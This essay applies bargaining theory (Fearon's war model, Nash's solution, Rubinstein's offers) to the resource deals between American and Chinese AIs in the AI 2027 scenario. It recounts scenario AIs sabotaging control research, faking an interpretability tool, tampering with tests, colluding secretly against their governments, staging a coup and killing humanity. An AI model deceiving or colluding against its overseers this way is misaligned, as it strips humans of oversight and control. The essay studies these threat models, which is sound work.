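# Relative power and the division of resources between the American and Chinese AIs in AI 2027

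## The two deals and the balance of power behind them

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, is a dated, step-by-step scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop from 2025 to the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it on 3 April 2025. The story splits into two endings after October 2027. In the "race" ending, the AIs take over and kill humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, a committee of Americans keeps control of its AI, and the United States comes to dominate the world.

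In both endings of AI 2027, a very capable American AI and a less capable Chinese AI, each with a growing hold on its country's industry and armed forces, settle instead of fighting. The American side is stronger both times, yet the Chinese AI still gets something. This raises the question of why the stronger side concedes anything, and the harder question of how much it should concede. AI 2027 addresses both in a few sentences and a couple of footnotes, so the exact wording matters.

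AI 2027 was written period by period, by asking what would happen next, and was scrapped and restarted many times. The race ending was finished first and followed what seemed most plausible. The slowdown ending was written afterwards, as a best guess at how humans might stay in control from the same starting point. AI 2027 recommends neither ending as a plan, but it considers the choice to slow down better than the choice to race.

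The forecast in AI 2027 becomes less certain as the story goes on. For 2025 and 2026 it mostly extrapolates existing trends. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research and the effects compound, and AI 2027 compares guessing the strategy of an AI more capable than any human to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. Both deals fall in this less certain period, in 2028 and 2029. They rest on judgement about how two such systems would behave, and AI 2027 shows no calculation behind them.

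### How the story arrives at two rival AIs

In AI 2027, the fictional companies OpenBrain and DeepCent represent the leading American and Chinese AI developers. OpenBrain's strategy is to use each AI to help build the next. AI 2027 measures the strategy's success with an R&D multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with the AI's help than without it. With a multiplier of 1.5, a week of work yields the algorithmic progress that would otherwise take a week and a half. AI 2027 also closely tracks compute, the computing power available to train and run AI systems.

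In mid-2026 China holds about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute, made up of smuggled chips, older chips and domestic ones about three years behind the best, and DeepCent trails OpenBrain by about six months. The government responds by merging the country's AI researchers into a single effort under DeepCent and sending most new chips to one hardened site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model and allow whoever holds them to run it. The theft helps DeepCent a great deal, but six months later it is still moving at only half OpenBrain's pace, which AI 2027 attributes mainly to its shortage of chips.

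By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. Roughly, it likes succeeding at tasks and advancing AI research, and it treats everything else as an irritating constraint. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that it is sabotaging work on how to control its successor, and someone leaks their memo to the press. A joint committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent only two months behind.

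AI 2027 splits into two endings at this point. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a new line of AIs whose reasoning humans can at first read in plain English. By April 2028 this line has produced Safer-4, which is vastly smarter than the best humans in every field and does what its American overseers want. DeepCent never pauses in the same way. In the slowdown ending, its leaders suspect that their model has the same problem as Agent-4, but to avoid falling further behind they adopt a quick fix, which doesn't work. In both endings, the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, is misaligned and is the weaker party to the deal.

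### The deal in the race ending

The race ending has two agreements, about a year apart. In 2028 nearly everyone in Washington trusts Agent-5, but DeepCent-2 does not, because it sees Agent-5 behaving as it would itself if it had the chance. The two AIs' goals differ somewhat, so an alliance is not automatic, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans. AI 2027 does not give the terms of this agreement.

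In public, the hostility gets worse. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America in Beijing. Both governments then reduce human involvement in military decisions and give the AIs whole industrial zones to run. By the end of 2028, those zones produce a million robots a month. The arms race benefits both AIs because it leads their governments to give them factories and weapons sooner than they otherwise would have.

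In 2029 the two governments agree to end their arms buildup. The AIs themselves propose the centrepiece of the treaty, a single successor called Consensus-1 that will replace them both and be programmed to want America, China and everyone else to flourish. AI 2027 calls this a sham. The real compromise is between the two misaligned AIs, which preferred to avoid a war. Consensus-1 takes on "the distorted values of both parents", and no other AI is left to oppose it. It waits until it is sure of winning, and in mid-2030 it kills humanity with biological weapons.

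AI 2027 does not state in this ending how the two AIs divide what they have won. DeepCent-2 presumably gets something, because Consensus-1 carries its values as well as Agent-5's. The only other evidence is a description of 2035, when robots are spreading through the solar system and Agent-4's version of utopia covers the Earth, with datacentres, laboratories, particle colliders, and engineered human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of it all. Nothing in the description is recognisably Chinese, but AI 2027 explains in a footnote that the Chinese counterpart of Agent-4 is also represented in this utopia, perhaps with somewhat different goals, and that the details were left out because "it didn't seem important". The 2035 scene is therefore not evidence that the American AI took nearly everything, since it would look the same whether the Chinese AI's share was 5% or 45%.

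### The deal in the slowdown ending

The slowdown ending is much more explicit. At a summit in June 2028, some of the American delegates wear earpieces connected to Safer-4 and the Chinese delegates consult DeepCent-2 on laptops, so in practice the AIs steer both sides of the talks. Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be loyal. The Americans offer to prove this if they can examine DeepCent-2's weights, but the Chinese think the offer is a trick. The Americans then offer a set of tests, which the Chinese have older models run in their own datacentres. The results clear DeepCent-2, which may well have tampered with them. The Chinese government therefore has no good way to find out that DeepCent-2 is serving its own interests.

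In July DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 without its government's knowledge. It admits, in a way it can later deny, that it does not care about China. It wants to accumulate power, compute and certain kinds of information, pursue research tasks forever, and colonise the stars for resources. It says it would sell out the Chinese population "for a song" and asks what Safer-4 will offer. Safer-4 replies that its own alignment succeeded and that it will one day help its American overseers fill the universe with colonies of Americans and their allies.

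The deal between Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 mainly concerns outer space. AI 2027 states that "Safer-4 and its American partners are more powerful than DeepCent-2 and China", so Safer-4 gets property rights to "most of the resources in space" and the Chinese side gets the rest. DeepCent-2 cares little about Earth or its people, so it lets Safer-4 do more or less as it likes there. If Safer-4 wants to overthrow the Chinese government and install an American puppet state, DeepCent-2 will agree in return for "an extra few percent of resources".

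AI 2027 explains how the AIs arrive at these shares in one footnote, which describes the process as more like a game-theoretic calculation than a traditional negotiation. (Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.) The footnote does not name the calculation or list its inputs.

In this wording, "most" could mean any share above half. AI 2027 doesn't state what the "few percent" is a percentage of. The natural reading is everything in space, but it could also be some smaller pool. The comparison of power counts each AI together with its country, although DeepCent-2 is about to betray China. The word "therefore" implies that the stronger side gets more because it is stronger, but not that shares are proportional to strength, so a side twice as strong need not get twice as much.

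In July 2028, AI 2027 also leaves it conditional whether Safer-4 ever gives DeepCent-2 the extra few percent in exchange for the overthrow. Around 2030, however, pro-democracy protests spread in China, the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them, and the AIs on both sides carry out a bloodless coup they had planned for years. This is consistent with the exchange having happened, in which case DeepCent-2's final share is the original remainder plus the few percent, but AI 2027 never confirms it.

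Safer-4 reports the whole conversation accurately to the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a decoy, a peace treaty that gives both countries practically everything they want. In a footnote, AI 2027 considers whether the White House could use superhuman lie detectors to prove to the Chinese leaders that their AI had betrayed them. It argues that Beijing would distrust any detector an American AI had built, and that DeepCent-2 could sabotage a Chinese one.

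### Replacing the chips

Both deals use the same enforcement mechanism. The two sides jointly design Consensus-1 and the hardware for it (in the slowdown ending, chips that can run nothing else). Each side then replaces its old chips under international monitoring, at a pace that lets both finish at about the same time. Once most of the chips in both countries run the new AI, a side that broke the deal would have to fight its own infrastructure as well as its rival's.

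An appendix to AI 2027 considers what happens if one side defects when the replacement is 30% complete. That side faces the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, plus all of its adversary's infrastructure. Hidden datacentres do not help much, because the AI on the converted infrastructure is required to hunt for them. Swapping the most important chips first makes cheating riskier early on, when the converted share is still small. AI 2027 concedes that nobody could build such an AI today. It predicts that building one will be easy once someone has solved the general problem of giving a superhuman AI the goals its designers intend, because an AI that will reliably follow a company's rulebook will reliably follow a treaty. It predicts that monitoring will stay tricky.

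Consensus-1 has a slightly different role in each ending. In the race ending, it replaces both AIs and pursues a blend of their goals. In the slowdown ending, its first duty is to enforce a treaty, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. The AIs that negotiated the treaty continue to pursue their own aims within its terms.

### How strong each side is

AI 2027 bases the split on relative power. It describes each side's power at various points in the story, in a mix of numbers and adjectives.

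| Date in the story | Branch | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | before the fork | about six months ahead | 12% of world compute |
| August 2027 | before the fork | OpenBrain 20% of world compute, all US companies 70%; multiplier of 25 | 10% of world compute; multiplier of 10; two months behind |
| November 2027 | race | Agent-5 enters use inside OpenBrain | three months behind |
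| December 2027 | slowdown | similar capability; five times the compute | similar capability |
| February 2028 | slowdown | Safer-3, multiplier of 200 | DeepCent-1, multiplier of 150 |
| 2028 | race | Agent-5 "wildly superintelligent" by mid-year | DeepCent-2 "mildly superhuman" early in the year |

In August 2027 OpenBrain alone has twice China's compute, and all American companies together have seven times China's. China's one advantage is that DeepCent already uses almost all Chinese compute, while American compute is split among competing companies. In the slowdown ending, the President invokes the Defense Production Act in November 2027, a law that lets the US government direct private industry. He uses it to end the advanced AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%, which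 gives it the fivefold advantage over China. The other American compute, 20% of the world total, is in small clusters or runs critical applications. AI 2027 describes no such merger in the race ending.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain also loses its lead in AI capability and then regains it. It shuts down Agent-4, which could speed up AI research 70-fold, and the safer replacement provides only about a 20-fold speedup at first. DeepCent catches up within about two months. By February 2028 OpenBrain's extra compute has put it narrowly ahead again, with a 200-fold speedup to DeepCent's 150-fold.

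These multipliers measure the speed of AI research. AI 2027 gives no figure for military strength at any date, and it calls the multipliers "highly uncertain estimates". By February, American cyberattacks and the precautions they force on China are slowing Chinese progress by 40%, up from about 25% in December. AI 2027 does not specify whether the Chinese multiplier of 150 already includes this slowdown. If it does not, the effective Chinese multiplier is 90, and American research is moving more than twice as fast as Chinese research instead of a third faster.

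In both endings, the dates of the capability descriptions also make the two AIs hard to compare. The slowdown deal comes in July 2028, but the last numbers are from February and describe Safer-3 and DeepCent-1, the predecessors of the two AIs that bargain. For the months between, AI 2027 says only that DeepCent was close behind in April. In the race ending, it describes DeepCent-2 as mildly superhuman in early 2028 and Agent-5 as wildly superintelligent in the middle of the year. Six months matters more here than in ordinary politics, since AI 2027 estimates that the copies of Agent-5 live through about a century of thinking in that time. Still, Agent-5 was already far beyond the best human AI researchers in November 2027, when DeepCent was three months behind. The American lead is almost certainly wider in the race ending than in the slowdown ending, but the slowdown ending is the one with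 an explicit split of resources.

Real measurements from late 2026 show a division of chips close to the scenario's and a somewhat smaller gap between the models. *Geopolitics of AI* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimated that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The scenario has 70% and 10% for August 2027. Using the same data, the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) wrote in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, so the gap was still widening. Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* had put Chinese companies at just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips, which by Epoch's median estimate made up roughly a third of China's compute. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*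 (Raschka, 2026) compared the best publicly available American model with models whose weights anyone can download, a group that Chinese developers lead. On 3 December 2026 the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026. Both lags are shorter than the six months the scenario has for mid-2026, and Chinese developers did not need a theft of American weights on the scenario's scale to get this close. But both figures compare public releases, and Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Kokotajlo and colleagues made the same point about January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 model about a month after its release.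 They judged the true gap to be wider because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months before releasing it.

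## Why rivals would rather divide than fight

In the race ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues give one reason for the deal between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, which is that the AIs "didn't want to have to fight each other". According to a well-known argument in political science, this is nearly enough to explain why the stronger side would give anything away. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from the puzzle that wars happen even though both sides lose lives and money in them. Both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war produced. To explain a war, one therefore has to show both that a government expected to gain from it and what stopped the two governments from finding a deal that both preferred.

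### The bargaining range

Fearon treats war as a lottery. Two sides, A and B, want to divide something with a total size of 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p and B wins all of it with probability 1 − p. Whatever the outcome, A loses cA and B loses cB by fighting, measured in the same units as the prize. On average, A gets p − cA from war and B gets 1 − p − cB.

In a peaceful split, A gets x and B gets 1 − x. A does better than it would in a war if x is more than p − cA. B does better if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as x being less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any x between p − cA and p + cB to war. This interval is the bargaining range. Its width, cA + cB, is the surplus, or the total the two sides save by not fighting, so the range exists whenever that total is positive.

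In Fearon's example, two sides are dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each on average, so neither would accept less, but any split that gives each at least $31 leaves both better off than fighting. Together they expect only $60 from war, so they could share another $40 by making a deal. Many accounts of war leave out this surplus and show only that both sides expect to profit from fighting, as they do here.

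For the two AIs, take the following numbers as the standard example. The total is 1, the stronger side's odds of winning are 5/6, and war destroys a fifth of whatever the two are fighting over. These figures are assumptions for illustration, and none of them comes from AI 2027. The winner of a war would collect 0.8 instead of 1, so war is worth 5/6 × 0.8 = 0.667 to the stronger side and 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.133 to the weaker. Any share from 0.667 to 0.867 for the stronger side beats war for both, and the surplus is 0.2. (In Fearon's notation cA is 0.167 and cB is 0.033. The stronger side bears more of the cost because it is more likely to inherit the damaged prize.)

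Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses the same set-up for conflict between AIs and people, with d for the fraction that war destroys. The stronger side's share has to lie between p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The paper prints the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is the value of war to the weaker side. In the standard example, it would make the upper limit 0.133, which is below the lower limit.

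Fearon needs three assumptions for the range to exist. There must be a true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The prize must be divisible finely enough for some split to fall inside the range. And neither side can enjoy gambling for its own sake. Caution widens the range, because a cautious side will give up more to avoid a lottery. Suppose each side values a share by its square root, a common way to represent someone who prefers a certain half to a coin flip for everything. If the stronger side has a 5/6 chance of winning, it would accept any certain share above 0.694 rather than fight, and the weaker side would accept any above 0.028, even if war destroyed nothing.

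### What a war would cost the AIs

A footnote in AI 2027 explains why Agent-5 decides against an open coup against the humans in December 2027, though it could plausibly launch one. Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed, because starting to colonise space a few years late would lose only a tiny fraction of everything it could ever reach, while a failed coup could lose nearly all of it. The humans still have nuclear weapons and a lead in physical capabilities, and might stop Agent-5 permanently.

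The footnote is about people, not DeepCent-2, and AI 2027 treats that same month as the last in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control. That particular danger fades in 2028, but the same comparison applies to a rival AI, which would lose little by waiting and could never recover from defeat. An agent that reasons this way should give up a lot to avoid a one-in-six chance of defeat.

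The "cost of war" is harder to define when the prize is outer space. Fearon measures costs relative to the value of the stakes, and a war that flattened every factory on Earth would destroy only a tiny fraction of the galaxy's resources. The cost could still be large if there is a substantial chance that the two AIs wreck each other's chips and factories, neither recovers, and nobody gets the prize. For a party that cares only about the average outcome, a 20% chance of this is as bad as the certain loss of a fifth of the prize. This is the more natural way to read the d of 0.2 in the standard example, and much depends on that number, which AI 2027 never estimates.

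### How rational sides end up fighting anyway

If a range always exists, something must keep the two sides from agreeing on a point inside it. Fearon found two convincing explanations, private information and commitment problems, and a third, indivisible goods, that he thought logically possible but weak. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) asked the same question about artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AIs with broadly human abilities or better, in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of the same series, Clifton considered which of Fearon's causes such systems could escape.

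Private information is what each side knows about its own strength and resolve that the other can't see. Suppose the weaker side in the standard example believes that its chance of winning is 1/2 instead of 1/6. It will hold out for 0.4, the stronger side still wants 0.667, and no split gives them both enough. Some split is still acceptable to both as long as the odds that the two sides give themselves add up to less than 1.25. In principle they could share what they know and agree on the odds. Fearon argues that they don't because each gains by bluffing, and because the truth can be dangerous to reveal. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence, but explaining its plan would have helped Russia to defeat it, and the Russians had no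 reason to believe Japan's estimate without an explanation.

The two sides can also agree on the odds of winning and still fight, because one doesn't know how much the other minds a war. Fearon shows that the uncertain side then usually does best by demanding enough to run some risk of war. The President's choice in the slowdown ending fits this well. In February 2028 Safer-3 lays out three strategies: hold back and let China overtake, race for an advantage big enough to crush China, or make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants. It warns that racing could provoke a war, possibly a nuclear one. The President chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose". He hopes that China won't fight and that, if it does, there will be time for a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons. He hasn't ruled out an acceptable deal, but he is gambling on getting more than a deal would give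 him. Five months later both governments sign a treaty.

In the race ending, the Chinese leader offers unprecedented concessions in November 2027 in exchange for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" In Fearon's model, a lead is a reason to demand better terms. It justifies refusing to talk only if the side that is ahead expects its advantage to keep growing.

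Clifton thinks AGIs might handle private information better than governments do. Two AGIs could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them send back only the facts needed to strike a bargain. One side could also reveal its strength on condition that the other commits not to exploit what it learns. Governments usually prove their resolve by doing something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising an army, which can start the war it was meant to prevent.

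The better the two AIs in AI 2027 already understand each other, the less of this they would need. Goldstein lists many reasons why humans and AIs would misjudge each other's strength. Nobody can convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory, AIs think on a different timescale, the two sides may analyse the same data differently, and they have never fought before. Two AIs built in similar ways would share a timescale and probably much of their reasoning. DeepCent-2, for example, sees through Agent-5 by asking what it would do in Agent-5's place. But the two AIs would still have no earlier war to learn from, and AI 2027 never shows them agreeing on the odds of victory. DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4 through hints in its public writing, which reveal what it wants but not how well it could fight.

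Commitment problems arise when both sides would prefer a deal to war but at least one would have a reason to break it. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise not to shoot. States are in the same position when it pays to strike first. Suppose the stronger side's chance of winning is 0.9 if it attacks first and 0.75 if it is attacked first. Striking first would then get the stronger side 0.72 on average, or the weaker side 0.2, so the range of splits that both sides prefer to war shrinks from 0.667–0.867 to 0.72–0.80. If the gap between the two chances were more than a quarter, no split would hold without outside enforcement. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages alone had often caused wars, and thought they mostly made other causes worse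 by narrowing the range.

*Strong Artificial Intelligence* describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese AIs fight. On 27 May 2030 an American AGI takes full control of the country's defence systems. Within 12 hours its Chinese counterpart estimates the threat at nearly 100% and responds, and the two destroy each other along with virtually all advanced technology. The build-up in AI 2027 is similar, but its AIs talk to each other in secret first.

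Talking would not be enough without a way to hold each side to the result. In December 2027 of the slowdown ending, American and Chinese diplomats consider a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. They reach no agreement, partly because neither government trusts the verification technology, though its own engineers do, and partly because neither wants to look like it is giving in. The AIs get past this with Consensus-1, the kind of device Clifton had described in 2022 as a "value handshake". They also have no voters or domestic rivals to impress.

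Clifton gives three reasons why AGIs might still fail to divide resources peacefully, and they apply better to the first half of 2028 than to the second. Building a more transparent successor takes time, and an AGI that stops to do it may fall behind a rival that doesn't. AGIs may be able to start a destructive war before they can design a successor or inspect an opponent. And some minds may be so complicated that the only way to learn how willing they are to fight is to run a simulation that takes a lot of computation.

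A fourth difficulty comes from a scenario in AI 2027, where Agent-5 reassures its human overseers with a fake interpretability tool (a tool for reading a model's thoughts). The tool gives accurate results in every test, then falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. If Agent-5 is as far ahead of DeepCent-2 as the race ending implies, DeepCent-2 would have to worry about the same trick in the design of Consensus-1. AI 2027 argues that an AI like Consensus-1 will be easy to build, but doesn't consider the case where one partner can't fully check the other's work.

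The third cause is a prize that the two sides can't divide. Fearon's example is a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. He gave this cause little weight, because governments can add money or other issues to a deal, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argued that indivisible goods are really a commitment problem. In Clifton's example, two countries that both want a holy site could hold a lottery, but the loser would have no reason to honour the result. Neither difficulty looks serious for the AIs, because space divides easily and they trade the one awkward item, control of China, in the slowdown deal.

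Clifton adds another cause of war, which gets worse as the two sides get better at binding themselves. Two AGIs might each commit to a demand before learning what the other has committed to. In the standard example, the stronger side might commit to taking at least 0.80 and the weaker side to taking at least 0.30. Both demands lie inside the range, but they add up to 1.10, so the result is a war that neither side wanted.

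He also considers agents that don't experience conflict as a loss, such as one that wants its rival to do badly. Training that rewards an AI for beating opponents rather than for its own score could produce such spite. Nothing in AI 2027 suggests that either AI is spiteful. DeepCent-2 wants resources, and ruining its rival would gain it none unless it won.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that at least one of Fearon's causes must be present for war to happen, but that war need not follow, and whether it does is close to random. If so, the peace in both endings of AI 2027 is plausible, but the same situation could also have led to war.

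### Could the stronger AI simply win?

All of this assumes that the weaker side can put up a fight. Goldstein therefore limits his analysis to AIs of roughly human power. People don't bargain with an anthill before stepping on it, and he expects the losses from conflict to shrink as the gap in power grows. In AI 2027, the relevant gap is between the two AIs, however far both are above humans. If Agent-5 could defeat DeepCent-2 with almost no losses, it would have little reason to offer more than a tiny share of the resources.

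The formulas show how small the weaker side's share would be. The weaker side won't accept less than (1 − p)(1 − d), which is what it expects to get from war, and the stronger side would rather fight than concede more than 1 − p(1 − d). The numbers below are again assumptions.

| Stronger side's odds of winning | Share that war destroys | Least the weaker side accepts | Most the stronger side concedes |
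|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | 20% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| 5/6 | 1% | 16.5% | 17.5% |
| 99% | 20% | 0.8% | 20.8% |
| 99% | 1% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The objection holds only if the weaker side's chance of winning and the losses from war both approach zero. If war would cause few losses but the weaker side keeps its one-in-six chance, its share settles at about one sixth. If it is almost sure to lose but can still do a lot of damage, it may get anything from nothing to a fifth, depending on where in that range the two sides settle. Even when both approach zero, the theory predicts a deal, because the weaker side would do better with a tenth of a percent than with almost certain defeat.

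However, a deal on those terms would be fragile. The range of deals that both sides prefer to war is as wide as the share of resources that war destroys. If war destroys 20%, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning can add up to 125% before agreement becomes impossible. If it destroys 1%, they can add up to only about 101%, so a combined overestimate of just over one percentage point is enough to prevent a deal. The stronger AI would also have little reason to avoid a war, because it would lose almost nothing by fighting. In a very lopsided contest, the weaker side can therefore get only a tiny share at best, and is more likely to end up in a war that it loses.

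The race ending is closer to this case, since the American AI's lead is almost certainly wider there. Kokotajlo and colleagues also list weapons that could let one side win a war with few losses, such as undersea drones that tail enemy nuclear submarines and attack them all at once, which would remove the other side's ability to retaliate. But they suggest that this might take a few thousand drones, which would take time to build, and China is arming over the same months. By 2029 both countries have swarms of tiny poisonous drones and new missiles designed to get past new interceptors. DeepCent-2 could probably do serious damage by then, even if it had little hope of winning, so the race ending is nearer to the third row of the table than to the last.

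Agent-5 might have avoided this by striking in early 2028, before the build-up, though AI 2027 doesn't discuss that option. It would have had to fight with whatever the American military already had, and it would have lost the rival whose threat was getting it factories and weapons. Its preference for reliability over speed also weighs against an early strike.

In the slowdown ending, the gap is narrower, and China makes vague threats of war, potentially nuclear, several months before the deal. The American side also has more to lose in a war, because Safer-4 serves Americans, who would count the deaths in a nuclear exchange as a catastrophe, while DeepCent-2 regards the Chinese population as an annoyance and would care only about losing hardware. Fearon's model allows for this because it has separate terms, cA and cB, for what each side loses by fighting. If avoiding mass death were worth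 an extra 0.1 to the American side, the least it would accept in the standard example would fall from 0.667 to 0.567, and the most DeepCent-2 could get would rise from 0.333 to 0.433. An aligned AI can therefore have a weaker bargaining position than an equally strong misaligned one, because it cares about more of the things that a war would destroy.

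## How a share is fixed: disagreement points, the Nash solution and outside options

In the standard example, any split that gives the stronger AI between 0.667 and 0.867 of the prize is better than war for both AIs. This explains why they would make a deal, but it leaves a fifth of the prize open, and the weaker AI could get anywhere from 13% to 33% of the total. Predicting a single split requires further assumptions about how the two sides bargain. Under the best-known assumptions, from a paper by John Nash, the split falls exactly in the middle of the range. In a later model, where war happens only if a side chooses it, the weaker AI gets the most it can within the range, 33%.

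### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, tried to work out how much two people who can cooperate in several ways should each expect to gain from the opportunity. He assumed that both are highly rational, equally good at bargaining, and fully informed about what the other wants. He measured what they want in utility, a scale on which a gamble is worth the average of its possible results. If someone is indifferent between a third of a prize for certain and a coin flip for all of it, then a third has half the utility of the whole for that person. Nash set the zero of each person's scale at the disagreement point, which is what they get if the two don't cooperate, and measured gains from there.

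He then required the result to meet four conditions:

- The two sides waste nothing. They never settle on a deal if another available deal is better for both.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, both gain the same amount. Nash described this as equality of bargaining skill.
- The units don't matter. Doubling every number on one side's scale leaves the deal unchanged.
- Options that the two sides would have passed over don't matter either. If someone removes them, the deal stays the same. Later writers call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

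The only rule that satisfies all four conditions is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. To prove this, Nash rescaled both utilities so that this deal gives each side a gain of 1. No other deal can then have gains that total more than 2, because if one did, the two sides could agree to a gamble between it and the (1, 1) deal that had a product above 1. So all the possible deals fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which the gains never total more than 2. In that set, the first two conditions make (1, 1) the solution. Going back to the real set only removes unchosen options, so (1, 1) is still the solution.

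The rule can produce gains that look unequal. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings without using money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves him 12 units better off and Jack 5. These gains can't be compared, because Bill's units and Jack's are on separate scales. If both can pay in money, and both value it in proportion to the amount, the rule simplifies to giving each the same profit.

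In the standard example, the two AIs split the gains from a deal equally if each values resources in proportion to how much it gets. War is the disagreement point, worth 0.667 to the stronger side and 0.133 to the weaker. A deal saves 0.2, so each side gets 0.1 more than its war value, and the split is 0.767 to 0.233. The product of the gains is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, compared with about 0.009 at a split of 0.80 to 0.20.

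Nash's conditions specify a result but not the process that leads to it. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, describe a game that Nash published in 1953 to supply that process. Each side makes a single demand, and gets it if the two demands are compatible. Otherwise, both get the disagreement point. This game doesn't single out one split, because any split in the range is stable. If the weaker side is sure to demand 0.30, for example, the stronger can do no better than 0.70. Nash then made both sides slightly unsure of how much there is to divide, so that asking for a little more always slightly raises the risk of asking for too much. As the uncertainty shrinks, the stable demands approach his solution. The economist Rasmusen gives the intuition for a similar model, in which being tough makes a breakdown more likely. The side with the bigger share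 has more to lose from a breakdown, so it has less reason to be tough.

Two of Nash's assumptions fit AI 2027 badly. His 1950 paper covers only cases where neither person can affect the other without consent, and an AI with an army can. Treating war as the disagreement point is a reasonable fix, although it ignores that a side might choose its threats to make disagreement worse for the other. Equal bargaining skill is also doubtful in the race ending, where Agent-5 is far ahead. Weighting the two sides' gains removes that assumption. If Agent-5 were good enough to take two thirds of the surplus, the split would be 0.80 to 0.20. But no amount of skill could get it more than 0.867, because beyond that DeepCent-2 would rather fight. Weaker bargaining skill could therefore reduce DeepCent-2's share by at most ten percentage points here, much less than military weakness could.

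### Why a more destructive war means a more equal split

The same steps work for any odds and any amount of damage. The two sides' war values, p(1 − d) and (1 − p)(1 − d), add up to 1 − d, where d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. A deal therefore saves d, and each side gets half of it:

stronger side's share = p(1 − d) + d/2

Under this formula, the two sides divide what would survive a war according to their odds of winning it, and split equally what a war would destroy, because neither could have got that by fighting. With p at 5/6, the stronger side's share is 0.833 if war destroys nothing, 0.767 if it destroys 20%, 0.633 if it destroys 60%, and 0.5 if it destroys everything.

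Military strength also affects a side's share less when war would be more destructive. If war destroys nothing, raising the stronger side's odds of winning from 5/6 to 99% adds about 16 percentage points to its share. If war destroys 60% of the resources, the same improvement adds about 6. So a weaker AI gains from weapons that would destroy much of what is being divided, even if they could never win it the war. This is why the Chinese side's hints of nuclear war in the slowdown ending have some bargaining value. In the race ending, new interceptors should make war less destructive and the new missiles that evade them should make it more destructive, but AI 2027 doesn't indicate which effect is larger.

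The result depends on the war damaging the prize itself, so that the winner inherits the damage. In Fearon's notation, the sides instead have separate costs, cA for the stronger and cB for the weaker, and Nash's rule gives the stronger side p + (cB − cA)/2, where p is its chance of winning. Only the difference between the costs matters, so if a war would cost both sides the same, the split equals the odds of winning, however terrible the war is. A side that minds the war more does worse. If avoiding mass death is worth an extra 0.1 to Safer-4's American overseers, the American share falls from 0.767 to 0.717.

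### Bargaining by offers and counter-offers

Nash's formula treats a failure to agree as a single event, but in real talks a side that refuses an offer usually makes another one. Ariel Rubinstein modelled this in 1982, and Binmore and colleagues set out his model in their 1989 survey. One side proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes its own proposal a round later, with no limit on the number of rounds. Neither side can bind itself to an earlier offer, and a threat counts only if the side making it would want to carry it out. Impatience gives both sides a reason to agree, since a share is worth less the later it arrives.

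Suppose each round of delay makes any share worth 10% less to both sides, and call the proposer's share x. The other side could refuse, become the proposer, and get x a round later, which is worth 0.9x now. The first proposer therefore has to leave it 0.9x. Since x + 0.9x = 1, x is 0.526. The other side accepts immediately because it can't do better by waiting. The small advantage of going first disappears as the rounds get shorter, and two equally patient sides end up with half each.

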